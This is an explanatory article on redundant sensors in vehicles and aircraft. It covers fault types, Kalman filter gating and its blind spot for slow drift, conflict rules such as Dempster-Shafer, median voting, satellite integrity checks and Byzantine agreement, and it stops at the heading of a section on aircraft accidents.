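# Redundant sensors and conflicting readings in learned perception and control

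## What does it mean for sensors to back each other up?

Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate of, for example, a vehicle's position, its speed or the obstacles in its path. Cars, aircraft, ships and robots rely on it. It improves accuracy because the average of two noisy measurements of a distance is usually closer to the truth than either one alone. It can also let a machine keep working when one sensor fails, provided that the others supply the information the failed one supplied and the machine detects the failure. Adding sensors does not guarantee either condition.

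### From a reading to the brakes

A car's radar antenna sends out a radio signal and picks up the echo from a lorry ahead. A processor inside the radar turns the echo into a distance, a speed and an angle, and adds them to a list of targets. The sensor and this processing together make up one *channel*. A *modality* is a kind of sensing, so a car with three radars and a camera has four channels in two modalities.

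The reading then goes to an estimator, the software that combines readings from all the channels. The estimator also needs the radar's mounting position, the direction it points in and the time of the measurement to place the lorry in coordinates that all the channels share. It compares the new position with the one it had predicted and moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading. It does the same with readings from the camera and the lidar (ranging by laser), and the result is the *fused estimate*. A planner uses the fused estimate to choose a path and a speed, a controller turns the plan into brake pressure, and a display may show the lorry to the driver as an icon. Neither the controller nor the driver can determine from the position alone whether three channels supported it or only one.

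*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) describes a small drone as a network of components that run at different speeds: object detection at about 30 cycles a second, a three-dimensional map at 2, the planner at 10, the flight controller at 200, and inertial sensors at up to 1,000. The planner may therefore use a map that is half a second old. Because the components form a network rather than a single chain, one bad reading can also enter several of them by different routes.

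### Three arrangements

Engineers commonly classify sensor fusion by how the sources relate to one another. *A Review on Multisensor Data Fusion for Wearable Health Monitoring* (2024) credits this scheme to Durrant-Whyte. Redundant (or competitive) sources measure the same thing, as when eight optical pulse signals are used together to detect an irregular heartbeat. Complementary sources give different views that combine into a fuller one. Cooperative sources together provide information that none could provide alone. In the review's example, an accelerometer on the patient identifies the parts of a heart trace that movement has corrupted. A slightly different classification helps when thinking about faults, because "redundant" covers two cases with quite different weaknesses.

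Identical sensors can measure the same thing. An airliner has several airspeed probes, and *Multi-Sensor Data and Knowledge Fusion* (2020) gives the example of several cameras following one pedestrian. The readings are easy to compare, and their average is less noisy than any one of them. If the errors are independent and of equal size, averaging *n* readings divides the error by √*n*, so four sensors halve it. But independence is a strong assumption, because ice that blocks one probe may well block its neighbours. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single event disables several channels together.

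Different types of sensor can also measure the same thing, as radar and lidar both measure the distance to the lorry. This helps when conditions impair only one type, as darkness severely impairs a camera but not a lidar. However, the readings are harder to compare because the sensors have errors of different sizes and distributions and report at different times from different positions on the car.

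Other sensors measure different things, as when a camera reads road signs and a radar measures closing speed. Each sensor gives the system more information, but if one fails, the other cannot supply what is lost.

*Robust Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion* (2019) treats full overlap and no overlap between sensors as extreme cases. Five radars aimed at one object can confirm each other's readings but add no new information, while completely different sensors each add some. Many practical systems fall in between and have *partial redundancy*, meaning that a second sensor can replace the first for some tasks or conditions but not all.

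### What camera, radar and lidar can replace

The table below draws mainly on *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a survey of faults in the sensors that vehicles use to perceive their surroundings.

| Sensor | What it measures | What blinds it | Task without a full substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Brightness and colour across an image; distance only by inference from geometry | Darkness, glare, low sun, fog, droplets or dirt on the lens | Reading the colour of a traffic light |
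| Radar | Distance, speed and angle of objects, from radio echoes | Water or dirt on its cover, interference from other radars, indirect echoes that create ghost targets | Distance and speed in thick fog |
| Lidar | Distance to many thousands of points, from laser light | Fog, rain and snow, dirt on its window, dark surfaces and wet asphalt that return little light | Precise three-dimensional shape, by night as well as by day |

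Fog can quickly remove the overlap between sensors. Laser light crosses the fog twice, out and back. The software toolkit that Possenti and colleagues released with their survey models the loss by multiplying the strength of each return by exp(−2σ*r*), where *r* is the distance and σ the density of the fog. They relate σ to the visibility *V* by *V* = 3.912/σ. At half the visibility distance the exponent is −3.912, so an object there returns about 2 per cent of its clear-air signal. They use the formula to grade the severity of simulated fog, and warn that it does not predict the range of a real lidar. Radar loses far less in the same fog, so it can take over from the lidar for keeping a distance from the lorry, but not for tracing the exact edge of an obstacle.

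Whether sensors are redundant depends on the task and the conditions, so the number of sensors on a vehicle is a poor measure of redundancy. A camera and a lidar back each other up in finding a pedestrian at noon, but only the camera can tell red from green.

### Normal error, conflict and silent faults

Every healthy channel has some error. Gammelli and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which repeat and which an engineer can in principle model and remove, such as those from a badly calibrated lens, from random errors, which can't be predicted individually. Two healthy channels therefore disagree slightly all the time. A *conflict* is a difference between channels that is too large for their normal error to explain.

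Suppose a radar's distance readings have a standard deviation of 0.3 metres and a lidar's 0.1. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two readings has a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.1²), or about 0.32 metres. Ordinary measurement error can therefore explain a gap of half a metre, but not one of 6 metres, which is a conflict.

This calculation can fail because it depends on an assumption about which differences are normal. Designers commonly assume that errors average zero, are symmetric and cluster around one value. Gammelli and colleagues describe a case where this assumption is wrong. A sonar may be accurate most of the time, but some materials reflect its pulse in a way that makes the measured distance too long. These errors form a second cluster, entirely on one side of the first. An estimator that makes the usual assumption will misjudge which differences are normal.

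Some faults produce an obvious gap or an error message. A *silent fault* is one in which the channel keeps giving plausible but wrong readings and reports no error. Most of the ways in which a channel goes wrong can be silent, at least some of the time:

| Fault | What the output does | Silent? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of signal | Data stop, or arrive empty | No, if anything checks for missing data |
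| Noise | Readings scatter more widely; stray points appear | Seldom, because the scatter shows |
| Constant bias | Every reading is off by the same amount | Yes |
| Slow drift | The error grows over minutes or months | Yes |
| Frozen value | The last good reading repeats | Yes, unless software checks for stale data |
| Spikes | A reading jumps far from its neighbours | No, if brief; a steady radar ghost can pass for an object |
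| Misalignment | The sensor works but points the wrong way | Yes |
| Delay | The reading describes an earlier moment | Yes, unless time stamps are correct and software checks them |
| Deliberate falsification | An attacker feeds the sensor a counterfeit signal | Yes, if the attacker is competent |

Tiny drift errors in an inertial unit build up fast. The unit contains gyroscopes, which measure rotation, and accelerometers. To get a position from them, software works out which way is down, subtracts gravity from the measured acceleration, and integrates twice. Suppose gyroscope drift makes the estimated tilt wrong by a tenth of a degree. The software then subtracts gravity in slightly the wrong direction, which leaves a false sideways acceleration of 9.81 × sin 0.1°, or about 0.017 metres per second squared. After one minute the position is wrong by half of that times 60², roughly 31 metres,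 although none of the readings has jumped or stopped. Gammelli and colleagues explain that the remedy is to check periodically against an outside reference, such as a satellite position. The satellite position can correct the drift as long as the satellite signal is itself correct.

Delay is also easy to underestimate. The Possenti toolkit simulates it by delivering a frame 1, 2, 4 or 8 frames late, which is up to 0.8 seconds for a lidar running at 10 frames a second. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 24 metres in that time, so a stationary obstacle ahead would appear 24 metres farther away than it is, even if the frame had no other fault.

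With misalignment, the trouble lies between the sensors. A knock to a bracket shifts everything that one sensor reports relative to everything that the others report, "while each sensor still appears healthy", as Possenti and colleagues put it. A health check that looks at one channel at a time has little to find. (Their own term "silent failure" means something else, by the way: a crashed driver that stops sending data. In their toolkit the camera version repeats the last good frame, which here counts as a frozen value.)

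Comparing a sensor's readings with those from a second channel can expose a silent fault, because the fault may show up as a conflict. If the sensors are only partly redundant, this can't catch every fault. For example, Possenti and colleagues list a camera white-balance error strong enough to tint the whole image. If that error made a red light look amber, neither the radar nor the lidar could expose it, because neither measures colour.

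### A catalogue of faults

Older reviews mostly classified sensor faults by sensor or by their effect on the vehicle. Possenti and colleagues classify camera, lidar and radar faults by root cause, in five categories with no separate one for attacks: hardware, environment, calibration, software inside the sensor, and combinations of these. Their toolkit implements the catalogue as 94 routines (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar, 26 for radar), each of which damages recorded data in a particular way, most at four levels of severity. Environmental faults account for 34 of the routines, hardware for 26, software for 16, calibration for 9 and combinations for 9.

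These counts describe the catalogue, not how often each fault occurs on the road. The severity levels are mostly rules of thumb that nobody has yet checked against measurements from damaged sensors. The researchers say the toolkit's results can show how sensitive a system is to a fault but should not be used as safety figures.

The least familiar faults are combinations of single faults. A small crack in a camera lens may do little harm on a dry day, but it can let in moisture, which condenses inside. Light then scatters and bends through both the crack and the droplets, so the distortion changes with the weather and can be far worse than either fault would cause alone. Testing for cracks and condensation separately would miss this. Possenti and colleagues built such cases by combining single faults from their list, so they are plausible mechanisms rather than failures observed in service.

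### Weights that nobody wrote down

All of this applies to any system that combines sensors. Where systems differ is in how they settle how much each channel should count.

In a designed estimator, an engineer specifies the expected error of each sensor, and the estimator gives more weight to readings from sensors with smaller expected errors. These figures may be wrong, but they are written in a file, so if the radar performs badly over a winter, someone can look up its figure and change it.

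A neural network that combines camera images and lidar points has many adjustable parameters, and training repeatedly changes them to reduce the network's mistakes on recorded examples. How much the output depends on each sensor is a by-product of this training and can vary from one scene to the next. No single parameter sets it, so an engineer has to measure it by experiment, for instance by blanking the camera and seeing how much the output changes. If all the recordings came from clean, well-aligned sensors, training did not reward the network for coping with a dirty one.

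The division is not sharp in practice. Gammelli and colleagues describe a range from structured pipelines to networks that map sensor data directly to actions, and note that combining the two is often useful. A car might use trained networks to find objects in each type of sensor data and a designed estimator to track them.

*Perception Beyond the Visible* (Mohan, 2026) gives an idea of how much the hidden weighting can hurt performance. Mohan writes that many networks that fuse camera and lidar implicitly assume clean inputs, and that adding a corrupted modality can make a network perform worse than it would with one sound sensor. Sensor failures and calibration drift can lower leading systems' scores by 5 to 16 points of panoptic quality, which measures how well a system labels a scene and separates the objects in it. Mohan's own method estimates how reliable the camera's features are and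 gives them less weight when they seem unreliable. He reports that it lost 1.2 points under sensor failures, while a strong rival lost about 5. He has a stake in this comparison, since the source is a research statement that presents his method as the remedy. The reliability estimate is also learned, so it too depends on what the training data contained.

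## How does a system combine readings, and what does it do when they conflict?

Once an engineer has specified each sensor's expected error, they can calculate how much each reading should count. The usual rule weights each reading in inverse proportion to its *variance*, which is the square of its standard error.

### Weighting by inverse variance

Suppose two altimeters measure the same height. Their readings are *z*₁ and *z*₂, and their errors are independent, average zero and have variances σ₁² and σ₂². Take a weighted average, *x* = *wz*₁ + (1 − *w*)*z*₂. Its variance is

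*V* = *w*²σ₁² + (1 − *w*)²σ₂².

To find the weight that makes *V* smallest, set the derivative 2*w*σ₁² − 2(1 − *w*)σ₂² to zero. This gives *w* = σ₂²/(σ₁² + σ₂²), which amounts to weighting each reading by 1/σ². Putting that weight back into the formula for *V* gives

1/*V* = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂².

The fused variance is always smaller than either of the original variances, though sometimes only slightly. For example, if a radar has a standard error of 0.3 metres and a lidar has one of 0.1 metres, the radar gets a weight of 10 per cent and the lidar gets 90 per cent. The fused standard error is 0.095 metres, about 5 per cent lower than the lidar's.

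Now suppose the altimeters read 100 and 160 metres, each with a standard error of 5 metres. The weights are equal, so the fused height is 130 metres, with a stated standard error of √12.5, or about 3.5 metres. But the difference between the readings should have a standard error of √(25 + 25), or about 7.1 metres. The actual difference of 60 metres is about 8.5 times that, which healthy altimeters would practically never produce.

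The stated error does not grow when the readings disagree, because the formula for *V* contains only the assumed variances, not the readings. Readings of 100 and 101 metres would also have produced a stated error of 3.5. A planner that receives "130 metres, give or take 3.5" therefore has no indication that the readings conflicted.

Statisticians correct for this by comparing the actual scatter with the expected scatter and enlarging the stated error by the ratio. Each reading here lies 30 metres from the average, so the squared deviations, divided by the variance, add up to 72, while the expected value is about 1. Multiplying the stated error of 3.5 metres by √72 raises it to 30, so the estimate becomes 130 metres with an error of 30. This error is more realistic, but the estimate is still poor if one altimeter is sound and the other broken, because then the true height is near 100 or near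 160 and almost certainly not near 130.

### The Kalman filter

A moving vehicle has to combine readings over time as well as across sensors. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, named after the engineer Rudolf Kálmán. It applies the same weighting, with a prediction taking the place of one of the two readings. Take a drone hovering at 100 metres, whose filter holds an estimate of 100 with a variance of 5. Each cycle has four steps:

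1. **Predict.** The drone is hovering, so the predicted height is still 100. Gusts may have moved it, so the filter adds an allowance, here 1.25, and the variance becomes 6.25.
2. **Form the residual.** The altimeter reads 103. The *residual*, the difference between the reading and the prediction, is 3 metres. (Engineers also call it the innovation.) Its expected variance *S* is the prediction's variance plus the altimeter's, 6.25 + 25 = 31.25.
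3. **Weight.** The share of the residual that the filter will accept, called the gain, is 6.25/31.25 = 0.2. This is the inverse-variance weight of the reading.
4. **Update.** The new estimate is 100 + 0.2 × 3 = 100.6. Its variance is (1 − 0.2) × 6.25 = 5, so the cycle can begin again with the variance it started from.

A practical filter tracks many quantities at once. PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, uses an extended Kalman filter, a version of the Kalman filter for systems whose equations are not linear. It tracks 24 quantities, including position, speed, orientation, wind and the biases of the drone's inertial sensors. The filter keeps recent readings in a buffer so that it can compare a late reading with the estimate for the time the reading was taken.

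The filter also tracks how the errors in these quantities depend on one another. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, which documents another open-source autopilot, explains that a satellite position can therefore correct the speed, tilt angles and gyroscope bias as well as the position. This accounts for much of the filter's value, but it also means that a false position, once the filter accepts it, corrupts quantities that the satellite receiver never measured.

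In the hovering example, the variance after the update is 5 regardless of the altimeter reading. A reading of 160 would give a residual of 60 and move the estimate by 12 metres, but the stated error would remain √5, or about 2.2 metres. Designers therefore add a test before the update.

### The gate

The test squares the residual and divides it by its expected variance, giving *r*²/*S*. If the sensor is healthy and the assumed variances are right, this value follows a chi-squared distribution and averages 1 for a single-number reading. The *gate* is a threshold on this value. *Drift with Devil* (2020), a security study of vehicle positioning, gives 3.841 as the usual threshold. The study's main target, a system from Baidu's Apollo project that fuses satellite, lidar and inertial data, uses a test of this type.

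The chi-squared statistic for a healthy reading of a single quantity exceeds 3.841 one time in twenty. For a healthy position reading with two coordinates, it exceeds 3.841 about 15 per cent of the time, and the threshold for one in twenty is 5.991.

For the drone, the gate extends √(3.841 × 31.25), or about 11 metres, either side of the prediction. A sudden reading of 160 metres has a score of 3,600/31.25 = 115, well above the 3.841 threshold, so the filter ignores it. Some systems limit the size of the correction instead of discarding the reading. This keeps a poor sensor in use but also lets every bad reading have some effect.

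The gate works well against sudden errors. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* shows the log of a flight in which interference, probably from a nearby radio tower, made the satellite receiver report wrong positions and speeds. The residuals for both rose past the alarm limit, and the drone switched to landing. In ordinary flight, good sensors stay well below the gate, typically scoring under 0.3 on a scale where the filter rejects anything above 1, according to ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*.

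A gate also distorts a common check on the filter, in which engineers average *r*²/*S* over time and compare the result with its theoretical value. They conclude that the filter overstates its errors if the average is too low and understates them if it is too high. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) points out that, without a correction, this comparison is not valid for readings that have passed a gate, because the gate has removed the largest values. With a threshold of 3.841, the accepted values from a healthy single-number sensor average about 0.76 instead of 1. An engineer who does not know this may reduce the assumed errors of a sound filter, which narrows the gate further. The average may also come out at 1 when the filter understates its errors.

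### A slow drift passes under the gate

The gate compares each reading with a prediction, and earlier readings from the same sensor helped to form that prediction. A slow enough error can therefore move the prediction along with it. Suppose the drone stays at 100 metres while its altimeter drifts upwards by 1 metre per reading. Leaving out random noise, the filter does this:

| Reading number | Altimeter (m) | Prediction (m) | Residual (m) | *r*²/*S* (gate at 3.841) | New estimate (m) |
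|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 100.0 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 100.2 |
| 5 | 105 | 101.6 | 3.4 | 0.36 | 102.3 |
| 10 | 110 | 105.5 | 4.5 | 0.64 | 106.4 |
| 20 | 120 | 115.1 | 4.9 | 0.78 | 116.0 |
| 60 | 160 | 155.0 | 5.0 | 0.80 | 156.0 |

The residual stops growing at 5 metres, because at that point the filter corrects the estimate by 0.2 × 5 = 1 metre per reading, which is as fast as the altimeter drifts. After sixty readings the altimeter shows 160 metres, the same value that the filter would have rejected if the reading had jumped there at once. The filter's estimate is now 56 metres too high, but it reports an error of only 2.2 metres.

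In general, the residual settles at the drift per reading divided by the gain. Ignoring noise, this filter lets through any drift slower than 0.2 × 11, or about 2.2 metres per reading. A filter with a smaller gain would catch slower drifts, because its estimate moves less toward each reading and the residual grows larger.

Another remedy is to average many residuals. Residuals from a healthy sensor scatter around zero, so their average should get closer to zero as more are included. In the example, a single residual has a standard error of 5.6 metres, so a residual of 5 metres is unremarkable. But the average of twenty residuals has a standard error of 1.25 metres, so an average of 5 metres is four standard errors from zero and reveals the drift.

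Accumulating residuals takes time, during which the error keeps growing. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) reviews an earlier method that used this approach to detect counterfeit satellite signals. It took 15 seconds to detect a false drift of 5 metres per second, by which time the position would have been wrong by 75 metres. The paper describes an attack of that size as fairly obvious. Another method, which compared satellite positions with cheap inertial sensors on a ground vehicle, took three minutes.

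The result also depends on what the designer assumes about normal residuals. *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection* (2022) simulated a ship whose satellite position drifted sideways at 20 metres a minute. Its detectors compared how well the recent residuals could be explained with and without a change in them. One detector assumed that the residuals followed a bell curve, and another estimated the shape of the curve from data. The researchers repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different starting times for the fault, to measure how much sooner the two detectors combined would raise the alarm than either alone.

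### A wrong estimate shuts out a correct sensor

Suppose the drifting altimeter now fails and the drone switches to a spare, which correctly reads 100 metres. The filter predicts 156 metres, so the residual is −56 metres and *r*²/*S* is about 100. The filter rejects the correct reading, just as it would reject a wildly wrong one. The gate measures how far a reading is from the filter's estimate, so it works only while that estimate is roughly right.

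While the gate rejects every reading, the filter adds its allowance of 1.25 to the variance each cycle, and the gate slowly widens. In this example it takes 630 readings, or about two minutes at five readings a second, before the gate accepts a residual of 56 metres. By then the gain has risen to 0.97, so the estimate drops at once to 101.7 metres.

This recovery depends on the faulty altimeter sending no readings. If it were still sending them, the filter would keep accepting them, because they agree with the estimate they produced. The variance would stay at 5, the gate would stay at 11 metres, and the filter would reject the correct altimeter's readings indefinitely.

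Few drones can wait two minutes, so autopilots also use a timer. ArduPilot's filter usually resets its position and speed to the satellite values after rejecting them for about 7 seconds. An adjustable limit on position uncertainty can trigger the reset earlier. Raising the limit lets the filter get through larger satellite errors without resetting, but it also gives compass or inertial unit errors longer to build up before satellite data corrects them. Using a gate followed by a reset assumes that a sensor is probably wrong if it disagrees briefly but probably right if it keeps disagreeing.

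PX4 lets the user choose between two versions of this assumption. Its default mode treats satellite navigation as generally reliable. Its *dead-reckoning* mode (dead reckoning means working out position from speed and heading) is for flights on which the satellites may be lost for good. If an operator turns satellite positioning on in mid-flight, PX4 behaves as follows:

| Mode | Satellite position is false | Satellite position is correct |
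|---|---|---|
| Default | Resets to the false position | Resets to the correct position |
| Dead reckoning | Rejects it | Uses it if the estimate is close; otherwise labels it faulty |

Each row contains one bad outcome. The filter can't avoid both, because a large residual looks the same whether the reading or the filter's estimate is wrong. The problem is worse at start-up, when PX4 has no earlier estimate to compare with the satellite position. It cannot detect a false position, so the operator has to notice the error on the map.

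Readings can conflict even when the sensors are working correctly. PX4's documentation describes a drone that flies up a slope at a constant height above the ground. Its downward-facing range finder correctly measures no change in distance, while its accelerometers correctly measure the climb. These readings conflict because the filter wrongly assumes that the ground is flat. After 5 seconds, the filter either resets its height to match the range finder or, if another height source is active, marks the range finder as faulty.

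### When channels share their errors

Inverse-variance weighting assumes that errors are independent, and a common-cause failure violates that assumption. Suppose the errors of two altimeters have a correlation ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. If each reading has variance σ², their average has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2. When each altimeter has a standard error of 5 metres, the true standard error of the average is 3.5 metres at ρ = 0, 4.3 at ρ = 0.5 and 5 at ρ = 1. A filter that assumes independence will calculate 3.5 metres in every case.

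Correlation can also arise in software. Suppose two computers on a ship each estimate its position using the same satellite reading, then exchange estimates. If each treats the other's estimate as independent evidence, it counts that reading twice. If they keep exchanging estimates, the stated error keeps shrinking even without new measurements.

*Covariance intersection* is a method for cases in which the designer doesn't know the correlation. It divides one unit of trust between the two sources, giving a fraction ω to one and 1 − ω to the other:

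1/*V* = ω/σ₁² + (1 − ω)/σ₂²

*x* = *V*[ω*z*₁/σ₁² + (1 − ω)*z*₂/σ₂²]

The software chooses the ω that makes the fused error smallest. Whatever the correlation between the inputs' errors, the stated error of the result is never too small, provided that neither input's own error was understated. For a single quantity, the method can never improve on the better of the two sources. With two equally accurate altimeters, *V* is 25 for every ω, so the stated error remains 5 metres.

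Covariance intersection becomes useful when the sources are good at different things. Suppose a radar locates a lorry to within 1 metre along the road and 10 metres across it, and a camera does the reverse. With equal weights (ω = 0.5), covariance intersection gives a fused error of 1.4 metres in both directions. Assuming the sensors' errors are independent would give 1.0 metres. The error is 0.4 metres larger because covariance intersection allows for an unknown correlation, but the result is still far better overall than either sensor alone, which has a 10-metre error in one direction.

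Covariance intersection accounts for shared errors but does nothing about conflict between readings. Given readings of 100 and 160 metres and equal weights, it again returns 130 metres, now with a stated error of 5 metres.

### Near-certainty from two conflicting sources

A related problem arises when sensors classify objects instead of measuring them. *Dempster–Shafer theory*, which Arthur Dempster introduced and Glenn Shafer developed, lets a source assign belief to single options or to groups of options, such as "either a pedestrian or a pole". A source can therefore represent ignorance without assigning equal probability to every option. Dempster's rule for combining two sources multiplies their beliefs, discards the products of contradictory beliefs, and scales up the rest to add up to 1.

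Lotfi Zadeh constructed an example to show how badly combining conflicting readings can go wrong. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* works through it with three options and the numbers below. The car sensors are added here to make the example concrete. A camera assigns 0.9 to a pedestrian, 0.1 to a plastic bag and 0 to a pole. A lidar assigns 0.9 to a pole, 0.1 to a plastic bag and 0 to a pedestrian.

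A plastic bag is the only option to which both sources assign any belief, and the product of those beliefs is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The other products all come from conflicting options and add up to 0.99. Dempster's rule discards them and divides 0.01 by 0.01, so the car's combined belief in a plastic bag is 1, even though each source gave it only 0.1.

Other rules treat the conflict differently:

| Rule | What it does with the conflicting 0.99 | Result |
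|---|---|---|
| Dempster | Discards it and scales up the rest | Bag 1 |
| Yager | Assigns it to "unknown" | Unknown 0.99; bag 0.01 |
| Dubois and Prade | Assigns each part to "one or the other" | Pedestrian or pole 0.81; pedestrian or bag 0.09; pole or bag 0.09; bag 0.01 |
| Proportional redistribution (one version) | Divides each part between the two options in conflict | Pedestrian 0.486; pole 0.486; bag 0.028 |

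For a car, Yager's result and that of Dubois and Prade have the advantage that the disagreement remains visible to whatever software comes next.

Defenders of Dempster's rule reply that the inputs were misspecified. A belief of zero means that an option is impossible, so the camera has ruled out a pole and the lidar has ruled out a pedestrian. Only the bag is left, so the rule has drawn the correct conclusion from absurd premises. No real detector can justify a belief of zero. If each sensor instead moves 0.01 of belief from its top option to the one it had ruled out, the combined belief in the bag falls from 1 to 0.36. If each moves 0.05, it falls to 0.11.

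*DSmT*, which advocates a rival theory, reports that the researcher Rolf Haenni called Zadeh's example misleading, and objects that Haenni solved a modified version and left the original unanswered. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* also criticizes the rule. A common recommendation is to *discount* each source before combining them, moving part of its belief to "unknown" to allow for its unreliability. The paper argues that discounting doesn't fix every problem with the rule, and that no theory can determine in advance when the rule's result is safe to use.

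The reply seems right for sensors, since every sensor can fail and the inputs should reflect that. But the inputs are hard to set. Raising one input from 0 to 0.01 cut the answer from 100 per cent to 36 per cent, and raising it to 0.05 cut the answer to 11 per cent. Few engineers know from data which of those values is right for their detector.

Two altimeters, each with a stated standard error of 5 metres, read 100 and 160 metres. Modelling their errors with a bell curve effectively rules out an error of 60 metres. If the model instead assumes that each altimeter has one chance in a thousand of being broken, and that a broken one may show anything from 0 to 1,000 metres, then it is about a hundred billion times more likely that one is broken than that both are healthy. The resulting probability distribution for the altitude has two equal peaks, at 100 and 160 metres, and almost no probability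 at 130. This correctly describes what the two readings show, but it does not settle which altimeter to believe.

### Voting

*Detection* means finding that some channel is wrong, and *isolation* means finding which one. A system with two channels that measure the same thing can detect a fault but can't isolate it without further evidence. A system with three can isolate a single fault, because the two healthy channels agree with each other.

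A simple way to combine three channels is to take the middle value. With readings of 100, 101 and 160 metres, the middle value is 101, whereas the average is about 120. This method needs no assumed variances and no threshold. If only one channel is faulty, the middle value always falls within the range spanned by the two healthy readings, whether the faulty reading is above both, below both or between them. A slow drift in the faulty channel cannot move the middle value out of that range, however long it continues. With 2*f* + 1 channels, the middle value stays within the range of the healthy readings even if *f* channels are faulty.

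Taking the middle of three readings fails when two faulty channels agree. If the true height is 100 and the readings are 100, 160 and 161, the middle value is 160. Software that then disconnects the outlier will remove the only correct altimeter, leaving two faulty ones that agree with each other. Something like this happened on an Airbus A320 near Perpignan in 2008, when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze at similar values. How often this happens depends on how likely the channels are to fail together, which can't be inferred from the number of channels.

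Voting between different types of sensor can fail in ordinary bad weather. Suppose a car's camera, lidar and radar vote on whether there is a lorry ahead. In thick fog, the camera and lidar may both miss a lorry that the radar detects, so the radar is outvoted two to one. A fair vote would have to exclude sensors that could not have detected the lorry, which requires an estimate of each sensor's current range.

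How well redundant sensors protect an autopilot depends on how it uses them. In its standard configuration, the PX4 autopilot selects one set of inertial sensors before the data reach the filter. This protects against a sensor that stops sending data, but not against one that sends bad data. With two satellite receivers, PX4 also uses one at a time, choosing by the type of position fix and the number of satellites in use. A receiver locked on to strong counterfeit signals might meet both criteria.

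PX4 can also run several filters in parallel, each with a different combination of inertial unit and magnetometer. It supports up to four of each, for a possible sixteen filters, although its developers report tests with four filters on a typical processor. A selector compares the filters' internal consistency and uses the most consistent one. This can isolate a stuck or suddenly biased inertial unit even when there are only two, because each filter also checks its unit against other evidence, such as satellite positions and air pressure. With three or more inertial units, the selector can also use the median, which isolates a large gyroscope error faster.

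### Four, five and six satellites

A satellite navigation receiver works out its distance from each satellite by timing the signal, but its own clock is slightly wrong. It therefore needs four satellites to solve for four unknowns: its three coordinates and the clock error. With exactly four satellites, some position always fits the measurements perfectly, even if one of the signals is false.

A fifth satellite lets the receiver detect a faulty signal. If all five signals are sound, one position fits them all to within normal error, and if one is badly wrong, no position does. But the receiver can't tell which satellite is faulty, because leaving out any one leaves four, and some position fits any four signals perfectly. With six satellites, leaving out one leaves five, enough to test for consistency. Only the group without the faulty satellite will be consistent, so the receiver can identify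 that satellite and exclude it.

*Chapter 1. Air Navigation*, a guide for pilots from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the same counts of four satellites for a position, five to detect a fault and six to exclude it. A barometric altimeter can replace one satellite in the fault checks, reducing the last two counts to four and five. The National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995) says only that five "may" reveal a large error and that six "may" identify its source. The counts are minimums, since whether a particular error shows up also depends on its size and the satellites' positions in the sky.

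Aviation calls this self-check *receiver autonomous integrity monitoring*, or RAIM. The FAA warns that ground stations can take up to two hours to detect and correct an erroneous satellite transmission, so the receiver needs its own check. The GPS constellation of 24 satellites should keep at least five in view everywhere, which is enough to detect a fault but not always to exclude the faulty satellite. The receiver issues one warning when it has too few satellites to run the check and a different one when the check finds an inconsistency. In the first case, the position may be correct, but the receiver cannot confirm it.

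The RAIM check assumes that faults affect satellites one at a time. A faulty repeater in a hangar, which rebroadcasts satellite signals for maintenance work, can shift all the signals together, so that they remain consistent with one another but give a false position. The FAA calls RAIM only partially effective against this, and adds that air traffic controllers may be the only people able to notice the error.

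### When one sensor gives different values to different computers

All these votes depend on every computer receiving the same readings, but a faulty channel may give them different ones. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gives the example of a sensor that puts a borderline voltage on a wire, which one computer reads as a 0 and another as a 1. Sharing a wire therefore doesn't guarantee that computers receive the same value. Two computers can also get different values from a healthy sensor if they read it while its value is changing.

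"The Byzantine Generals Problem" describes generals, some of them traitors, who can communicate only by messenger. In a vehicle, the equivalent is one sensor sending a height to several computers. All healthy computers must use the same value, and if the sensor is healthy, that must be the value it sent.

Two computers that share one sensor cannot always agree on a height by exchanging the readings they received, if either the sensor or a computer may be faulty. In the first case, the sensor is healthy and sends 100 to both computers, but the second computer is faulty and reports that it received 160. In the second case, both computers are healthy, but the sensor is faulty and sends 100 to the first and 160 to the second. The first computer cannot distinguish these cases, because in both it receives 100 from the sensor and a report of 160 from the second computer. It must use 100 in the first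 case, where the sensor is healthy, so it must also use 100 in the second. By the same reasoning, the second computer must use 160 whenever the sensor sends it 160. In the second case, the two healthy computers therefore act on different heights.

A third computer solves the problem. Each computer passes what it received to the other two, then takes the middle of the three values. If a faulty sensor sends 100, 130 and 160 to the three computers, they all end up with the same list and choose 130. If the sensor is healthy and sends 100, but one computer is faulty, each healthy computer has 100 from the sensor, 100 from the other healthy computer and an arbitrary value from the faulty one, so it chooses 100.

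Lamport and colleagues prove that a system needs at least 3*f* + 1 units to tolerate *f* units that may send different messages to different receivers, which means four units for one fault and seven for two. The total includes the sensor as well as the computers. Ordinary voting on shared readings needs only 2*f* + 1. They also show that approximate agreement is just as hard to reach as exact agreement.

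The number of messages rises steeply as a system tolerates more faults, because it needs more rounds of relaying. The last round alone takes 6 messages to tolerate one fault among four units and 120 to tolerate two among seven. Signatures that a faulty unit can't forge remove the 3*f* + 1 requirement, because a computer can then prove what the sensor sent it. In the two-computer example, each computer would show the other its signed value, and both would see that the sensor had signed two different heights.

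The procedure makes the computers agree on a value, but that value may be wrong. In the example, all three computers chose 130, which came from a faulty sensor. Lamport and colleagues therefore recommend using several separate sensors for any important input and running this exchange for each one, so that every non-faulty computer votes on the same set of readings.

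## What have aircraft accidents shown about disagreeing sensors?

Airliners compare, filter and vote on the readings of duplicate sensors. When this fails, investigators can often work out from the flight recorder which channels were wrong and which one the software used. The seven accidents below are grouped by how the aircraft handled the conflicting readings.

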